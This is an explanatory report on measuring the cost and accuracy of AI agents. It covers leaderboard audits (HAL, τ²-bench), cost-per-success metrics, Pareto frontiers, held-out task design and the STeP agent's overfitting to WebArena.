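Developers sometimes use a model's size as a substitute for its running cost. When Mistral released Mixtral 8x22B, it published a chart comparing models by their active parameters, the internal numbers a model uses to process each token. On that chart, an earlier model, Mixtral 8x7B, appeared to cost about the same as Meta's Llama 2 13B. Kapoor and colleagues found that in June 2024 one provider, Anyscale, charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B as for Llama 2 13B. This is likely because a server has to hold all of a model's parameters in memory, including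 the ones it is not using. Buyers who pay by the token don't need the parameter count, because they can look up the price.

A model with a lower price per token can cost more to run, because some models use many more tokens for the same work. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (2026) compares eight reasoning models on 12 kinds of task. In 32% of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower listed price cost more in total, up to 28 times as much. Bragg and colleagues also found this with agents. Two models with prices per token between a third and a twenty-fifth of those of stronger models took more steps or got stuck in loops, so agents built on them cost twice as much and scored lower.

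### The NovelQA case

The way a benchmark presents its questions can also distort costs, as Kapoor and colleagues showed in a comparison on NovelQA. They used GPT-4 to answer about 2,300 multiple-choice questions on 88 novels. When they gave it each whole novel with all of that novel's questions at once, the run cost $99.80 and GPT-4 got 67.81% right.

Their retrieval agent instead indexes each novel once and gives GPT-4 ten 1,000-character passages for each question. It answered 67.89% of the questions correctly for $52.80, about half the cost.

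The gap is much wider when questions come one at a time. For the first question about a novel, retrieval costs about 5.1¢ (2.9¢ for the index and 2.2¢ for the answer), while reading the whole novel costs $1.115, nearly 22 times as much. For a second question, retrieval costs only another 2.2¢ because the index already exists, but the model has to read the novel again for $1.11, about 50 times as much.

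Kapoor and colleagues ran each method only once because of the expense. The prices are from May 2024, and caching would narrow the gap today. With a 90% discount on cached text, a second question asked before the cache expired would cost about 11¢, or five times as much as retrieval. Buyers estimating their own costs therefore need to know how many questions shared one reading of the text and how far apart they were asked.

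### Liu's audit of two leaderboards

Even a careful cost record can be wrong. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) checked two public leaderboards against their published logs without running any agents. The leaderboards were the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) of Kapoor and colleagues and the one for τ²-bench, the successor to TAU-bench. Liu found four kinds of error, all of which produced believable numbers.

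HAL's cost calculation sometimes counted the same model call twice. A call can pass through several layers of software, and HAL's logging tool may record it at more than one of them. The calculation added up all the records. Liu examined logs from 134 runs of a benchmark. The reported usage was exactly double the real figure in 70 of them and correct in 46. Overall, the reported costs were 36.5% too high.

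The error doubled some costs but not others, depending on the scaffold and the model's provider, so it could change how agents ranked by cost. An agent that cost $60 could appear at $120, behind one that cost $100. Readers had little chance of noticing. *TAU-bench Airline*, the HAL page for TAU-bench's airline tasks, listed Claude Opus 4.1 with a high reasoning setting at $149.98, when the logged calls came to $74.99. The page also ignored cache discounts, so even the corrected figure may be more than a user would pay.

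**Ungraded runs.** TAU-bench grades a run only if the agent calls a tool that closes the conversation, for example by transferring the customer to a human, or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. On the airline tasks, HAL's general-purpose scaffold, the Generalist, often sent a last message and quit instead. The grader scored only 51% of its runs, compared with 98% for Tool-Calling, a scaffold written for TAU-bench, and HAL stored the rest as failures. With those runs counted as failures, the Generalist trailed Tool-Calling by 13 points across nine models on the 41 tasks whose solutions involve reading or changing the database.

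When Liu graded the missing runs by the benchmark's own rule, the Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43% and the two scaffolds tied. Most of the increase came from tasks that require no change to the database, which an agent can pass by doing nothing. The new score is weak evidence that the Generalist handled those tasks well, although Tool-Calling had benefited from the same generous rule. On tasks that do require a change, the Generalist's accuracy still rose from 28% to 33%, and the agent had made the required change in all 23 newly passing runs. For individual models, the remaining gaps are mostly too small to interpret because each is based on one or two attempts at each of the 41 tasks.

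TAU-bench's grader checks a run by resetting the database and carrying out the correct solution. It does this through the same software the agent used, and that software adds the grader's actions to the agent's log. Liu found these added actions in 68% of 2,334 logs from airline tasks. In 58 of the logs, the agent had used no tools, yet the log showed a complete correct solution. Anyone who studied these logs or trained a model on them would have mistaken some of the grader's work for the agent's.

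**Re-grading that moved scores.** The developers of τ²-bench provide a command for grading old runs with newer code. Liu tried it on three sets of tasks:

- For banking, the developers had announced that scores would change. The new grading moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.
- For the airline, they had changed the criteria for 14 of 50 tasks without warning that old and new scores were not comparable. Re-grading changed 77 of 800 results, some in each direction, and moved models' scores by between −7 and +2.5 points.
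- For telecoms, the command failed to recognise one type of agent and rebuilt the test without the customer's tools. Four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and the command still printed them as normal results.

Liu reported the HAL problems on 3 September 2026. On 7 October, a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three. By then, HAL's pages carried warnings that some costs are too high by varying amounts, that the Generalist's airline scores are minimums, and that users should remove the reference solution from the logs. By 3 November, the team had not corrected the numbers, and the developers of TAU-bench and τ²-bench had not replied to Liu's reports.

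Liu's own audit also needed a correction. The first version missed 73 graded Generalist runs because the grader's actions were in the middle of the log, where Liu had not looked. The corrected method reproduces the recorded result for all 1,951 graded runs. Two leaderboards are too few to show how common such errors are, but Liu argues that other agent benchmarks combine logging, grading and old results in similar ways.

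Liu proposes some easy checks. Leaderboards should show the share of runs that the grader scored, since "30% accuracy, 51% graded" would have made readers suspicious. Cost totals should include only the outermost record of each call. The software should print the ratio of the total with nested records to the total without them, because a ratio of exactly two almost certainly means double counting. Logs should label each action as the agent's, the simulated customer's or the grader's. Each score should come with the version of the grader that produced it, and anyone who re-grades old runs should publish the changes task by task. Corrections should be included in the downloadable files, since people who already have the logs may never see a notice on a website.

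### How little benchmark papers disclose

HAL's errors were discovered because its team had published detailed logs. Many benchmark papers give no cost figures to check. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) scored eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older tests of language models. Each paper received 0, 0.5 or 1 for what it disclosed about the benchmark, the scaffold and environment, the model settings, the cost and the types of failure. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the older ones 0.66.

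Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted no disclosures of what it cost to run the models in the eight agent papers. The SWE-bench paper gave the computing time for training a model but not for testing one. The paper on AgentBench, a collection of eight test environments, gave the approximate number of model calls. Moghadasi and Ghaderi did not accept this as a cost because their scoring rules required tokens or dollars.

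The audit is small, and one person did the scoring in a single pass. For two benchmarks, OSWorld and MLE-bench, the auditor had only the paper's abstract and the project's code page, so the full papers may contain costs that the audit missed. The audit covers only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, and later papers that use them may report more.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest having the test software write the record automatically, and published additions of about 30 lines each that do this for two existing tools. Their template has fields for input and output tokens, tool calls, time, dollars and the source of the prices. It has no separate field for cached tokens, so it would not be enough to reprice the 30-round run above.

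### A recording checklist

- **Set-up:** the date, the provider, and the versions of the model, scaffold and grader.
- **Tokens for every run:** ordinary input, cache writes, cache reads and output, with a note on whether output includes reasoning. Mark any estimates.
- **Prices:** the rate for each type of token, the date of the price list, and any surcharges or discounts.
- **Other spending:** tool fees, computing time and experiments, with the cost of simulated users and grading listed separately.
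- **Outcomes:** every run, with failed, interrupted and ungraded runs counted separately.
- **Tuning:** the one-off cost of preparing the agent, including discarded versions.
- **Pattern of use:** how many questions or tasks shared the same cached or indexed text.
- **A final check:** the calculated total beside the provider's actual bill, which should expose any double counting.

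## Comparing agents by accuracy and cost together

A benchmark with good cost records gives two numbers for each agent, its accuracy and its cost, and the more accurate agent often costs more. Plotting accuracy against cost shows which agents are both less accurate and more expensive than some other agent, so users can rule those out. To choose among the rest, users have to decide how much they would pay for extra accuracy.

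### Drawing the frontier

The table lists six agents from the HumanEval experiment, in which Kapoor and colleagues compared elaborate coding agents with simple retrying. The costs are for one pass through all 164 problems.

| Agent | Cost | Accuracy | Best accuracy of any cheaper agent | On the frontier | On the hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one call | $0.05 | 73.9% | none | yes | yes |
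| Escalation | $0.27 | 85.0% | 73.9% | yes | yes |
| GPT-4, one call | $1.93 | 89.6% | 85.0% | yes | no |
| Warming (GPT-4) | $2.45 | 93.2% | 89.6% | yes | yes |
| LDB (GPT-4) | $6.36 | 93.3% | 93.2% | yes | yes |
| LATS (GPT-4) | $134.50 | 88.0% | 93.3% | no | no |

To find the Pareto frontier:

1. Sort the agents from cheapest to most expensive.
2. Keep the cheapest.
3. Go down the list and keep an agent only if it is more accurate than every cheaper one.

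Only LATS drops out, because three cheaper agents beat it.

The convex hull is the line a string would follow if stretched over the top of the plotted points. It can be found by dividing the gain in accuracy by the extra cost between each pair of neighbours on the frontier. Accuracy rises by 50 points per dollar from GPT-3.5 to escalation, 2.8 from escalation to GPT-4, 6.9 from GPT-4 to warming, and 0.03 from warming to LDB. On a hull, these rates can only fall. The rate rises after GPT-4, so GPT-4 lies below the hull and is removed. The step from escalation directly to warming gains 3.8 points per dollar, and the rates now fall at every step.

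### Why a random mix justifies the hull

A developer could reach any point on the straight lines between agents on the hull by choosing between two agents at random for each problem. Suppose a program sends each problem to warming with probability *q* and to escalation otherwise. On average, one pass costs $0.27 + $2.18*q* and solves 85.0 + 8.2*q* per cent of the problems. As *q* goes from 0 to 1, these averages trace the straight line from escalation to warming.

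With *q* = 0.76, the mix costs $1.93, the same as calling GPT-4 once, and solves 91.2% of the problems, compared with GPT-4's 89.6%. With *q* = 0.56, it matches GPT-4's accuracy for $1.49. Kapoor and colleagues include only agents on the hull in their frontier, so they exclude GPT-4 called once.

The argument holds only over many problems, since a mix may not match its average on a few, and only for users who can run both agents. Here both agents need example tests to determine when to stop. A single call to GPT-4 doesn't, so it may still be the best choice for someone who has no tests. Choosing at random is the crudest way to combine two agents, though, and a program that could tell hard problems from easy ones would do better than the straight line.

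### When a tenth of a point costs more than twice as much

LDB with GPT-4 stays on the frontier under the strict rule because it beats warming by 0.1 percentage points. That is about one extra success in 820 attempts (five runs of 164 problems). Warming's runs ranged from 92.1% to 93.9% and LDB's from 92.1% to 94.5%, so the lead could easily be luck.

Even if LDB's lead over warming is real, each additional solved problem costs about $24, because LDB costs $3.91 more per pass and solves only 0.16 more problems. Warming's average cost per solved problem is under two cents. Unless one more solved problem is worth $24 to the user, it is sensible to treat the two as tied on accuracy and use warming. If it is worth that much, the user should pay for more runs before believing the lead.

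Many steps along published frontiers are just as doubtful. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) reanalysed 262 runs on seven benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). They drew a frontier for each benchmark and tested whether each agent on it was more accurate than the next cheaper one. For 27 of the 35 steps, the evidence was inconclusive. On a small version of SWE-bench, the most accurate run cost $170.78. Another cost $34.16 and scored 14.6 points lower, but 48 tasks were too few to rule out that the two were equally good.

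That is a reason to test the cheaper agent further, but it doesn't show that the agents are equally accurate. Srinivasan and Menzies could be confident that two SWE-bench runs differed by less than ten points in only 4.8% of pairs. A useful plot would mark the uncertain steps along the frontier and show the cheap agents just below it as well as those on it.

### Four ways to get a single number

A frontier usually leaves several agents to choose from. In a July 2026 note, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed ways to combine accuracy and spending into one measure. Four of these methods suit ordinary benchmarks, and they can rank the same agents differently.

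Evaluators can compare agents by their **scores at a fixed spending limit**. With a limit of $2 for the HumanEval problems, the best single agent in the table is GPT-4 used once. With a limit of $3, it is the warming agent. METR considers this measure adequate when scores level off at modest spending, and less useful when they keep rising. Evaluators should run each agent with the limit in place. Reading its score partway through a longer run can mislead, because an agent may work differently when told it has less to spend.

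**Cost at a fixed score.** This measure is the lowest cost of reaching a target score. The cheapest agent that scores at least 85% is escalation, at $0.27, and the cheapest that scores at least 90% is warming, at $2.45. Studies of how fast AI is getting cheaper often use this measure. It gives no number for an agent that cannot reach the target, such as GPT-3.5 here. It can also miss progress if the target is one that both old and new models can meet. METR points to evidence that new models often reach scores that older ones could hardly have reached at any price.

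*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) calculates the expected cost of one success by dividing the expected cost of an attempt, *C*, by its probability of success, *R*. If attempts are independent, one success takes 1/*R* attempts on average, so its expected cost is *C*/*R*.

For a whole benchmark, the simplest version is total cost divided by tasks solved. Warming solves 93.2% of 164 problems, or 152.8 on average, for $2.45, or 1.6¢ per solved problem. LATS solves 144.3 for $134.50, or 93¢ per solved problem, which is 58 times as much. This is slightly more than the ratio of the total costs because LATS also solves fewer problems.

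Dividing total cost by total successes can hide tasks that an agent never solves. Suppose each attempt costs $1, and an agent solves half the tasks 60% of the time and the other half never. The totals give $3.33 per success. Erol and colleagues calculate the cost per success for each task separately, which gives $1.67 for half the tasks and an infinite cost for the rest. To get a finite average, they assume that a human expert does any task for which a model would be more expensive.

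Their results on ten models released up to early 2025 show how much the best choice of model depends on the task. For adding two-digit numbers, the small model Llama-3.1-8B cost about 1/400 as much per correct answer as OpenAI's o1. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the average cost with an expert as backup was $15.33 with the small model, $2.85 with o1 and $2.03 with o3-mini. Majority voting and having a model revise its own answers improved accuracy slightly, but rarely enough to justify the cost.

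Ranking agents by cost per success has a serious weakness, because a cheap agent can come first despite failing often. GPT-3.5 ranks first by a wide margin on HumanEval, at 0.04¢ per solved problem, although it fails on a quarter of the problems. The formula also works only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. If a person has to check the answers, *C* should include the cost of checking, which may exceed the cost of the model. METR mentions GDPval, a benchmark of professional work whose cost measures include expert review and rework.

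**Score minus the value of spending.** This measure requires the user to say what success is worth. METR's general version asks which score, obtained for free, would be as good as using the agent and paying for it. In the simplest case every solved task is worth the same amount *V*. For an agent that solves a share *s* of *n* tasks for a total cost of *x*, the adjusted score is then

*s* − *x*/(*nV*).

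If *V* is $1, warming's bill of $2.45 is worth 2.45 solved problems, or 1.5% of the 164, and its adjusted score is 91.7%.

| Agent | Cost per solved problem | Adjusted score if a solved problem is worth $1 | Adjusted score if it is worth 5¢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one call | 0.04¢ | 73.9% | 73.3% |
| Escalation | 0.19¢ | 84.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4, one call | 1.3¢ | 88.4% | 66.1% |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 1.6¢ | 91.7% | 63.3% |
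| LDB (GPT-4) | 4.2¢ | 89.4% | 15.7% |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 93¢ | 6.0% | below zero |

The best agent depends on *V*. GPT-3.5 is the best choice if a solved problem is worth less than 1.2¢, escalation between 1.2¢ and 16¢, warming between 16¢ and $24, and LDB above $24, if its tiny lead is real. GPT-4 used once is never the best choice. The corners of the hull are the agents that someone with a constant value per task should choose.

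The simple formula's weak point is that it gives every success the same value. METR notes that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%, for example if only a perfect record would let a company stop checking the work. A buyer in that position should estimate what the checking costs rather than use the formula.

### Which measure answers which question

METR mostly declines to recommend a measure for each situation. But its account of when each measure fails, together with the examples above, suggests the following matches between measures and situations.

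| Who is asking | Question | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Does a new design help when both agents have the same resources? | Score at a fixed limit, in tokens or model calls |
| Buyer with a required standard | What is the cheapest agent that meets it? | Cost at a fixed score |
| Buyer who can check answers and retry | What will each finished task cost? | Cost per success, including checks |
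| Buyer who knows what a finished task is worth | Which agent leaves the most value after its bill? | Score minus the value of spending |
| Employer comparing agents with staff | Who should do which tasks? | Cost per success for each task, beside the cost of an expert |
| Forecaster | What could an agent do if someone spent much more? | The whole curve of score against spending |

A single number is least useful to the forecaster, who cannot tell from it whether an agent would do better with more spending. METR also defines measures that compare agents with people, including an "expenditure horizon" based on the spending at which people catch up with an agent.

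### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard found

HAL was an attempt to make this kind of comparison routine. Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. On some benchmarks they used two scaffolds, often one written for the benchmark and one general-purpose, to see how much the scaffold affected the results. They also varied how much some models reasoned before each answer.

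The most expensive model tested reached the frontier on only one of the nine benchmarks. On eight of them, that model was Claude Opus 4.1, which cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, compared with $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5. Kapoor and colleagues left Opus out of the ninth, a web-browsing benchmark called Online Mind2Web, because they expected running it to cost about $20,000.

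Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest models, appeared on seven of the nine frontiers, more than any other model. Being on a frontier doesn't necessarily mean that a model solves many tasks. HAL's frontiers are hulls that start at zero cost and zero accuracy, since a buyer can always decide not to use an agent. The agent with the lowest cost per success is therefore always on the hull, even if it solves very little.

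The choice of scaffold could matter as much as the choice of model. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold scored 42.3% for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold scored 40.0% for $1,577. The OpenAI models were more accurate with SeeAct, and the Claude models were more accurate with Browser-Use.

More reasoning also helped less than expected. Kapoor and colleagues made 36 comparisons between a lower and a higher reasoning setting of the same model, with the same scaffold and benchmark. In 21 of them, the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. In their abstract, they describe this as reasoning "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the 21 include ties. If reasoning made no difference, about half the comparisons would come out lower by chance, and ties would add a few more. The result is therefore good evidence that the extra reasoning didn't reliably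 help these agents, but only weak evidence that it hurt them. The "high" setting was also modest, with a budget of 4,096 tokens for Anthropic's models, so the result is of little use for predicting the effect of a much larger budget.

HAL's dollar figures call for caution because of the double counting that Liu later found. Of the 94 leaderboard entries that Liu could match to detailed logs, 44 had doubled costs. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks, the costs were correct for all ten agents that simply asked the model for an answer, but most runs with the other two scaffolds were listed at about twice their real cost. A plot of those figures makes the simple agents look like better value, compared with the others, than they are.

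Some large cost gaps would remain after correcting for double counting. Kapoor and colleagues list two SciCode agents that both score 9.2%: o4-mini without tools for $1.74 and o3 with tools for $111.11. Halving the o3 figure still leaves it 32 times as high. The o3 price may also be out of date, since Srinivasan and Menzies found HAL runs charged at five times that model's later rate. If both errors applied in full, the o3 agent would cost about $11, still more than six times as much as the o4-mini agent. The difference in list prices also makes it unlikely that double counting alone kept Opus off the frontier. But a gap of less than a factor of two is not reliable until someone checks the logs.

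The two audits are hard to reconcile. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated costs from HAL's logs for 333 runs, and the typical published figure matched theirs. Liu found exact doubling in just over half of a smaller group of runs. The logs that Srinivasan and Menzies used may have already contained the duplicate records, in which case their recalculation would have repeated the doubling. Their clearest corrections concern other faults. For example, HAL listed one run at $489.29 instead of about $41.76, apparently because it counted cached tokens twice.

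### The leaderboards now

HAL no longer covers current models because its team has stopped adding them and now works on measuring agents' reliability. The team archived the code in July 2026. The site reports 26,597 runs, but its leading agents use models from 2025.

The team has also declared one of the benchmarks, CORE-Bench, solved. Agents in this test must reproduce the results of published research. Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code, scored 77.8% for $87.16, and 95.5% after the team corrected grading errors by hand. The best agent with the scaffold written for the benchmark had scored 51.1% for $412.42, using the older Opus 4.1. Accuracy rose sharply while cost fell, so an old frontier can greatly overstate what a given accuracy costs.

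In 2026 Arena, which ranks models partly by users' votes, added cost per task and a frontier to a leaderboard based on more than 1.7 million sessions in which people gave agents their own work. Arena splits each session into tasks and counts the cost of at most the first three. Later tasks cost more because the conversation has grown, and people stay longer with models they like, so counting every task would make popular models look inefficient.

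This is reasonable for comparing models, but it understates the cost for anyone who works in long sessions. Users also submit different tasks each day, and there is no fixed test of whether the agent succeeded. Arena's frontier is therefore more useful to a buyer than to a researcher who wants to know why one agent did better.

### Tuning an agent for both at once

When cost is plotted alongside accuracy, developers can optimize for both. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, used DSPy to find prompts for HotPotQA that were both accurate and short. Their program collected candidate worked examples from 50 questions. It then tried 16 combinations of settings, which determined how many and which examples to include, whether to add formatting instructions, and how random the model's output would be. It scored each combination on another 50 questions, and the researchers kept the most accurate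 of the efficient ones. They ran the final test five times on 200 separate questions, counting an answer as correct if the agent had found all the necessary articles.

Running costs in the table are per 100 questions, at May 2024 prices.

| Design | GPT-3.5: accuracy | Running cost | Tuning cost | Llama-3-70B: accuracy | Running cost | Tuning cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 43.6% | $0.10 | none | 44.8% | $0.19 | none |
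| Formatting instructions only | 37.7% | $0.07 | none | 52.7% | $0.11 | none |
| DSPy, basic | 47.0% | $0.38 | $0.03 | 62.2% | $0.66 | $0.03 |
| DSPy, random search | 49.5% | $0.38 | $2.70 | 61.7% | $0.64 | $4.82 |
| Tuned for accuracy and cost | 50.9% | $0.17 | $2.71 | 60.1% | $0.37 | $3.84 |

Tuning for both accuracy and cost cut the running cost by 53% with GPT-3.5 and by 41% with Llama. Accuracy stayed about the same with GPT-3.5 and was one or two points lower with Llama, a difference close to the variation between runs.

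With both GPT-3.5 and Llama, tuning for accuracy and cost together made up its extra tuning cost over basic DSPy, the cheapest alternative to tune, after about 1,300 questions. With GPT-3.5, random search, DSPy's more thorough method, cost almost as much to tune as joint tuning did, so joint tuning made up the difference after about nine questions. With Llama, joint tuning was cheaper than random search from the start. A developer who already planned to run a search would have had little reason to ignore prompt length.

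The table also shows why all the options should be plotted together. Llama with formatting instructions and no tuning was about as accurate as the best GPT-3.5 agent (52.7% against 50.9%) and cost about a third less to run. A developer who considered only GPT-3.5 would have paid for a search and still chosen an agent below the frontier.

The experiment is a small demonstration. The error ranges come from repeating the final test, so they don't account for the chance that another round of tuning would have found better or worse prompts.

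### Do prices change too fast for science?

One objection to comparing agents by dollar cost is that prices change, while a scientific measurement should mean the same thing next year. OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release. Srinivasan and Menzies found 16 HAL runs recorded at the old rate, which made o3 look five times as expensive as it had become, though the agents themselves had not changed. A large company may also charge less because of its size rather than because its model needs less computing.

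Kapoor and colleagues accept this for research on models, where they recommend controlling for computing power instead. They reject it for buyers, who need to know about price cuts. When the record includes token counts, anyone can redraw the plot using one set of prices, as Srinivasan and Menzies did for HAL.

Replacing dollars with tokens doesn't solve the problem for researchers, because a token from a large model generally takes more computing than one from a small model. Kapoor and colleagues drew HAL's frontiers both ways. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks when they used tokens, but only one when they used dollars. The token version counts a token from Opus the same as one from Gemini Flash, regardless of the computing each takes. Computing power would be a better unit, but AI companies seldom publish how much a call uses. Where estimates exist, they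 can show real progress. In the 2025 version of *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues cite a comparison by the research group Epoch AI in which o1 beat GPT-4o with retries even after accounting for the computing each used.

Price changes matter least when the agents use the same model. Almost all the cost of both warming and LATS comes from GPT-4. If OpenAI halved every GPT-4 price, both bills would halve, and LATS would still cost 55 times as much. Only an uneven change, such as a discount on cached text, could alter the ratio, and no plausible discount would close a gap that large. Dollar costs are therefore good enough for judging whether an elaborate scaffold is worth more than simple retrying with the same model. A dollar frontier that compares different models should include the date of its prices, and readers should expect to redraw it as prices change.

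## Choosing which tasks to hold out

A plot of accuracy against cost shows how agents did on one benchmark's tasks, and held-out tasks test whether they would do as well on others. A held-out task could be another bug from the same Python project or a job in a different profession. An agent might succeed at the first and fail at the second.

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues propose that the more general an agent's purpose is, the more the held-out tasks should differ from the ones its developers worked with. More questions of the same kind are enough to test a claim only that an agent can answer a certain kind of maths question, but testing a claim that an agent can use the web requires websites and tasks that its developers never worked on.

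### Four levels of generality

The narrowest claim is about one kind of task under unchanging conditions, such as school maths problems from the US. New samples of the same kind are enough to test it. For example, Jericho, a benchmark of text adventure games, uses one set of games for training and another for testing.

Testing whether an agent can handle one task under changing conditions requires shifted samples, which differ from the development tasks in the ways the real task is likely to vary. For example, a flight-booking agent should still work after the airline redesigns its website. PPNL, a path-planning benchmark, tests agents on grids with new sizes and new numbers of obstacles. WebShop, a simulated online shop, also tests its agent on real sites such as Amazon.

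If the claim covers a whole domain, such as using the web, the held-out set needs new tasks. Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on many websites, holds out two website categories, information and services.

Testing the broadest claim, that one agent can do unrelated kinds of work, requires holding out whole domains. Exgentic's *Open Agent Leaderboard* is an attempt to do this, running agents in varied environments without tuning them for any particular domain. Kapoor and colleagues are unsure whether such benchmarks are necessary, since it may be better to combine scores from several single-domain benchmarks. That would work only if the same agent were run on every benchmark without changes in between.

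The levels are easier to define than to apply. WebArena, a benchmark built on copies of websites, could be meant to test a few fixed errands or web use in general, and its developers did not make clear which. Kapoor and colleagues had to guess the intended level for many of the benchmarks they surveyed, based on how the papers presented them.

### What the survey of 17 benchmarks found

The survey compared what each benchmark seemed to measure with what it held out. The criteria were lenient, since a benchmark with a firm plan to add a suitable held-out set counted as having one.

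| What the benchmark is about | What it should hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| One task, fixed conditions | New samples | 1 of 1 |
| One task, changing conditions | Shifted samples | 3 of 6 |
| A whole domain | New tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Many domains | New domains | 0 of 2 |

Seven of the 17 benchmarks had no held-out set and no plan for one. Two of these, τ-bench and the tool-use benchmark MINT, planned to add new tasks, but Kapoor and colleagues did not count that as a plan to hold tasks out. Of the ten with a held-out set, five had one at the right level, while the other five held out tasks that were too similar to the development tasks. ALFWorld, for example, tests household agents in rooms they have not seen, but the tasks are of the same six types as the training tasks. GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, held out 300 questions, but it was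 unclear whether they differed in kind from the public ones.

These figures are from mid-2024, and some of the benchmarks have since changed. A corrected version of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, now has 178 training tasks and 100 test tasks. This adds the missing held-out set, but both sets cover the same three businesses (an airline, a shop and a telecoms company), so the test tasks don't measure how well an agent handles other kinds of business.

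### The STeP agent on WebArena

STeP is the survey's main example of the harm this can do. It led the WebArena leaderboard in 2024 with a score of 35.8%, more than twice that of the best agent in the original WebArena paper and over ten points ahead of the next competitor.

STeP's developers wrote fixed routines, called policies, for the kinds of task in WebArena. Several tasks on WebArena's copy of Reddit involve visiting a user's profile. STeP's policy for this adds "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address, which would stop working if the site changed the format of its profile addresses.

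Kapoor and colleagues point out that these small risks add up, since an agent may call such policies dozens of times in one task. Suppose each call has an independent 2% chance of failing after a site update. A task with 24 calls would then succeed only 62% of the time, even if the agent did everything else perfectly.

WebArena's sites never change, so the benchmark could not reveal this weakness. It also had no unseen sites. Kapoor and colleagues expect that STeP would have scored far lower on new sites because none of its policies would have applied, but they did not test this. The 35.8% was also unreliable because STeP's developers left out eight tasks and their logs recorded some failures as successes. In one, the agent correctly reported that the site would not let it post a question, but the log recorded the task as solved.

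In its defence, STeP aimed to show how to combine policies for a fixed set of tasks known in advance, not to build an agent for the whole web, so it made sense to write policies for those tasks. A company that needs the same ten tasks done on its own website every day might want such an agent, though it should still test what happens when the site changes.

The defence seems right, and it means the problem lies with the leaderboard rather than the agent. A buyer who saw STeP in first place would reasonably have assumed it was the best web agent available. Kapoor and colleagues hold the developers of the benchmark responsible for ruling out such shortcuts, rather than the developers of an agent.

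### A procedure, and a hard case

The rule leads to a fairly simple procedure:

1. Write the claim as one sentence that names the kind of work and the conditions.
2. List everything the agent's developers could have fitted it to, including tasks, websites, programming languages and graders. If a program tuned the agent, include what that program had access to.
3. List the ways in which future work will differ, and mark the differences that the claim covers.
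4. Hold out tasks that differ in the marked ways. Remove whole groups, such as every task on one website, because a random split can leave near-copies on both sides.
5. Freeze the agent. Run it and a plain, untuned version on both the development tasks and the held-out tasks, with the same spending limit.
6. Compare how much the tuning helped on each set. A lower raw score may only mean that the held-out tasks are harder.
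7. If no suitable tasks exist, narrow the claim to fit the tasks that do.

Choosing held-out tasks is hard when a company tunes a coding agent on SWE-bench, where every task comes from one of 12 Python projects, and then advertises "general programming skill". If the company holds out a random tenth of the tasks, a good result shows that the agent can fix other bugs in those 12 projects. Holding out three whole projects would support a claim about Python projects more broadly. SWE-bench's own held-out set was built in roughly this way, but the survey rated it too narrow for a benchmark about resolving GitHub issues because it had no projects in other languages.

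The advertisement claims more than that, because programming also includes writing new software, speeding up old software and moving data between systems. To support that claim, the company would need held-out tasks in several languages and of several kinds, none of which it had used for tuning.

Suppose the company starts with other languages. In this invented example, the plain agent solves 50% of the Python tasks and the tuned one solves 62%. On held-out tasks in Java and Rust, the plain agent solves 40% and the tuned one 41%. The tuned agent's score falls by 21 points, but the plain agent's score falls by 10 points too, so about half of the tuned agent's drop comes from harder tasks rather than overfitting. The remaining 11 points are the part of the gain from tuning that did not carry over.

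The company could still truthfully say that its agent solves 41% of these Java and Rust tasks, but not that its tuning had improved the agent's programming in general. Two languages are a small sample, however many tasks there are in each, so it would be safer to name them than to write "other languages".

A buyer who only writes Python doesn't need an agent that works in other programming languages. According to Kapoor and colleagues, whether an agent's failure in those languages is a problem depends on its purpose.

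### When a program does the tuning

STeP's developers wrote their policies by hand. Since then, developers have increasingly used programs that run an agent on a set of tasks, analyse its failures and rewrite its prompts or code. Such a program can try hundreds of changes and keep whatever raises the score, so it can overfit without anyone intending it. The scaffolds found by Gideoni and colleagues' searches, for example, scored more than ten points lower on new maths questions. Three studies from the second half of 2026 tested whether such gains carry over to agents' work on other tasks.

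*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) compares three tuning programs on hard tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. GEPA rewrites the agent's prompt. Meta Harness uses a coding agent to edit the scaffold's code. RELAI-VCL can change prompts, tools or code, and rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already do. Each program started with the same agent, built on GPT-5.5, and had 200 runs to improve it on 12 tasks. The researchers then tested the tuned agents on those 12 tasks and 10 new ones, with two runs per task.

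They mostly report scores for all 22 tasks together, which mixes old tasks with new. The scores for the ten new tasks can be worked out by subtraction:

| Agent | 12 tasks used for tuning | 10 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 15 of 24 runs (63%) | 10 of 20 runs (50%) |
| GEPA | 17 of 24 (71%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Meta Harness | 16 of 24 (67%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 of 24 (79%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |

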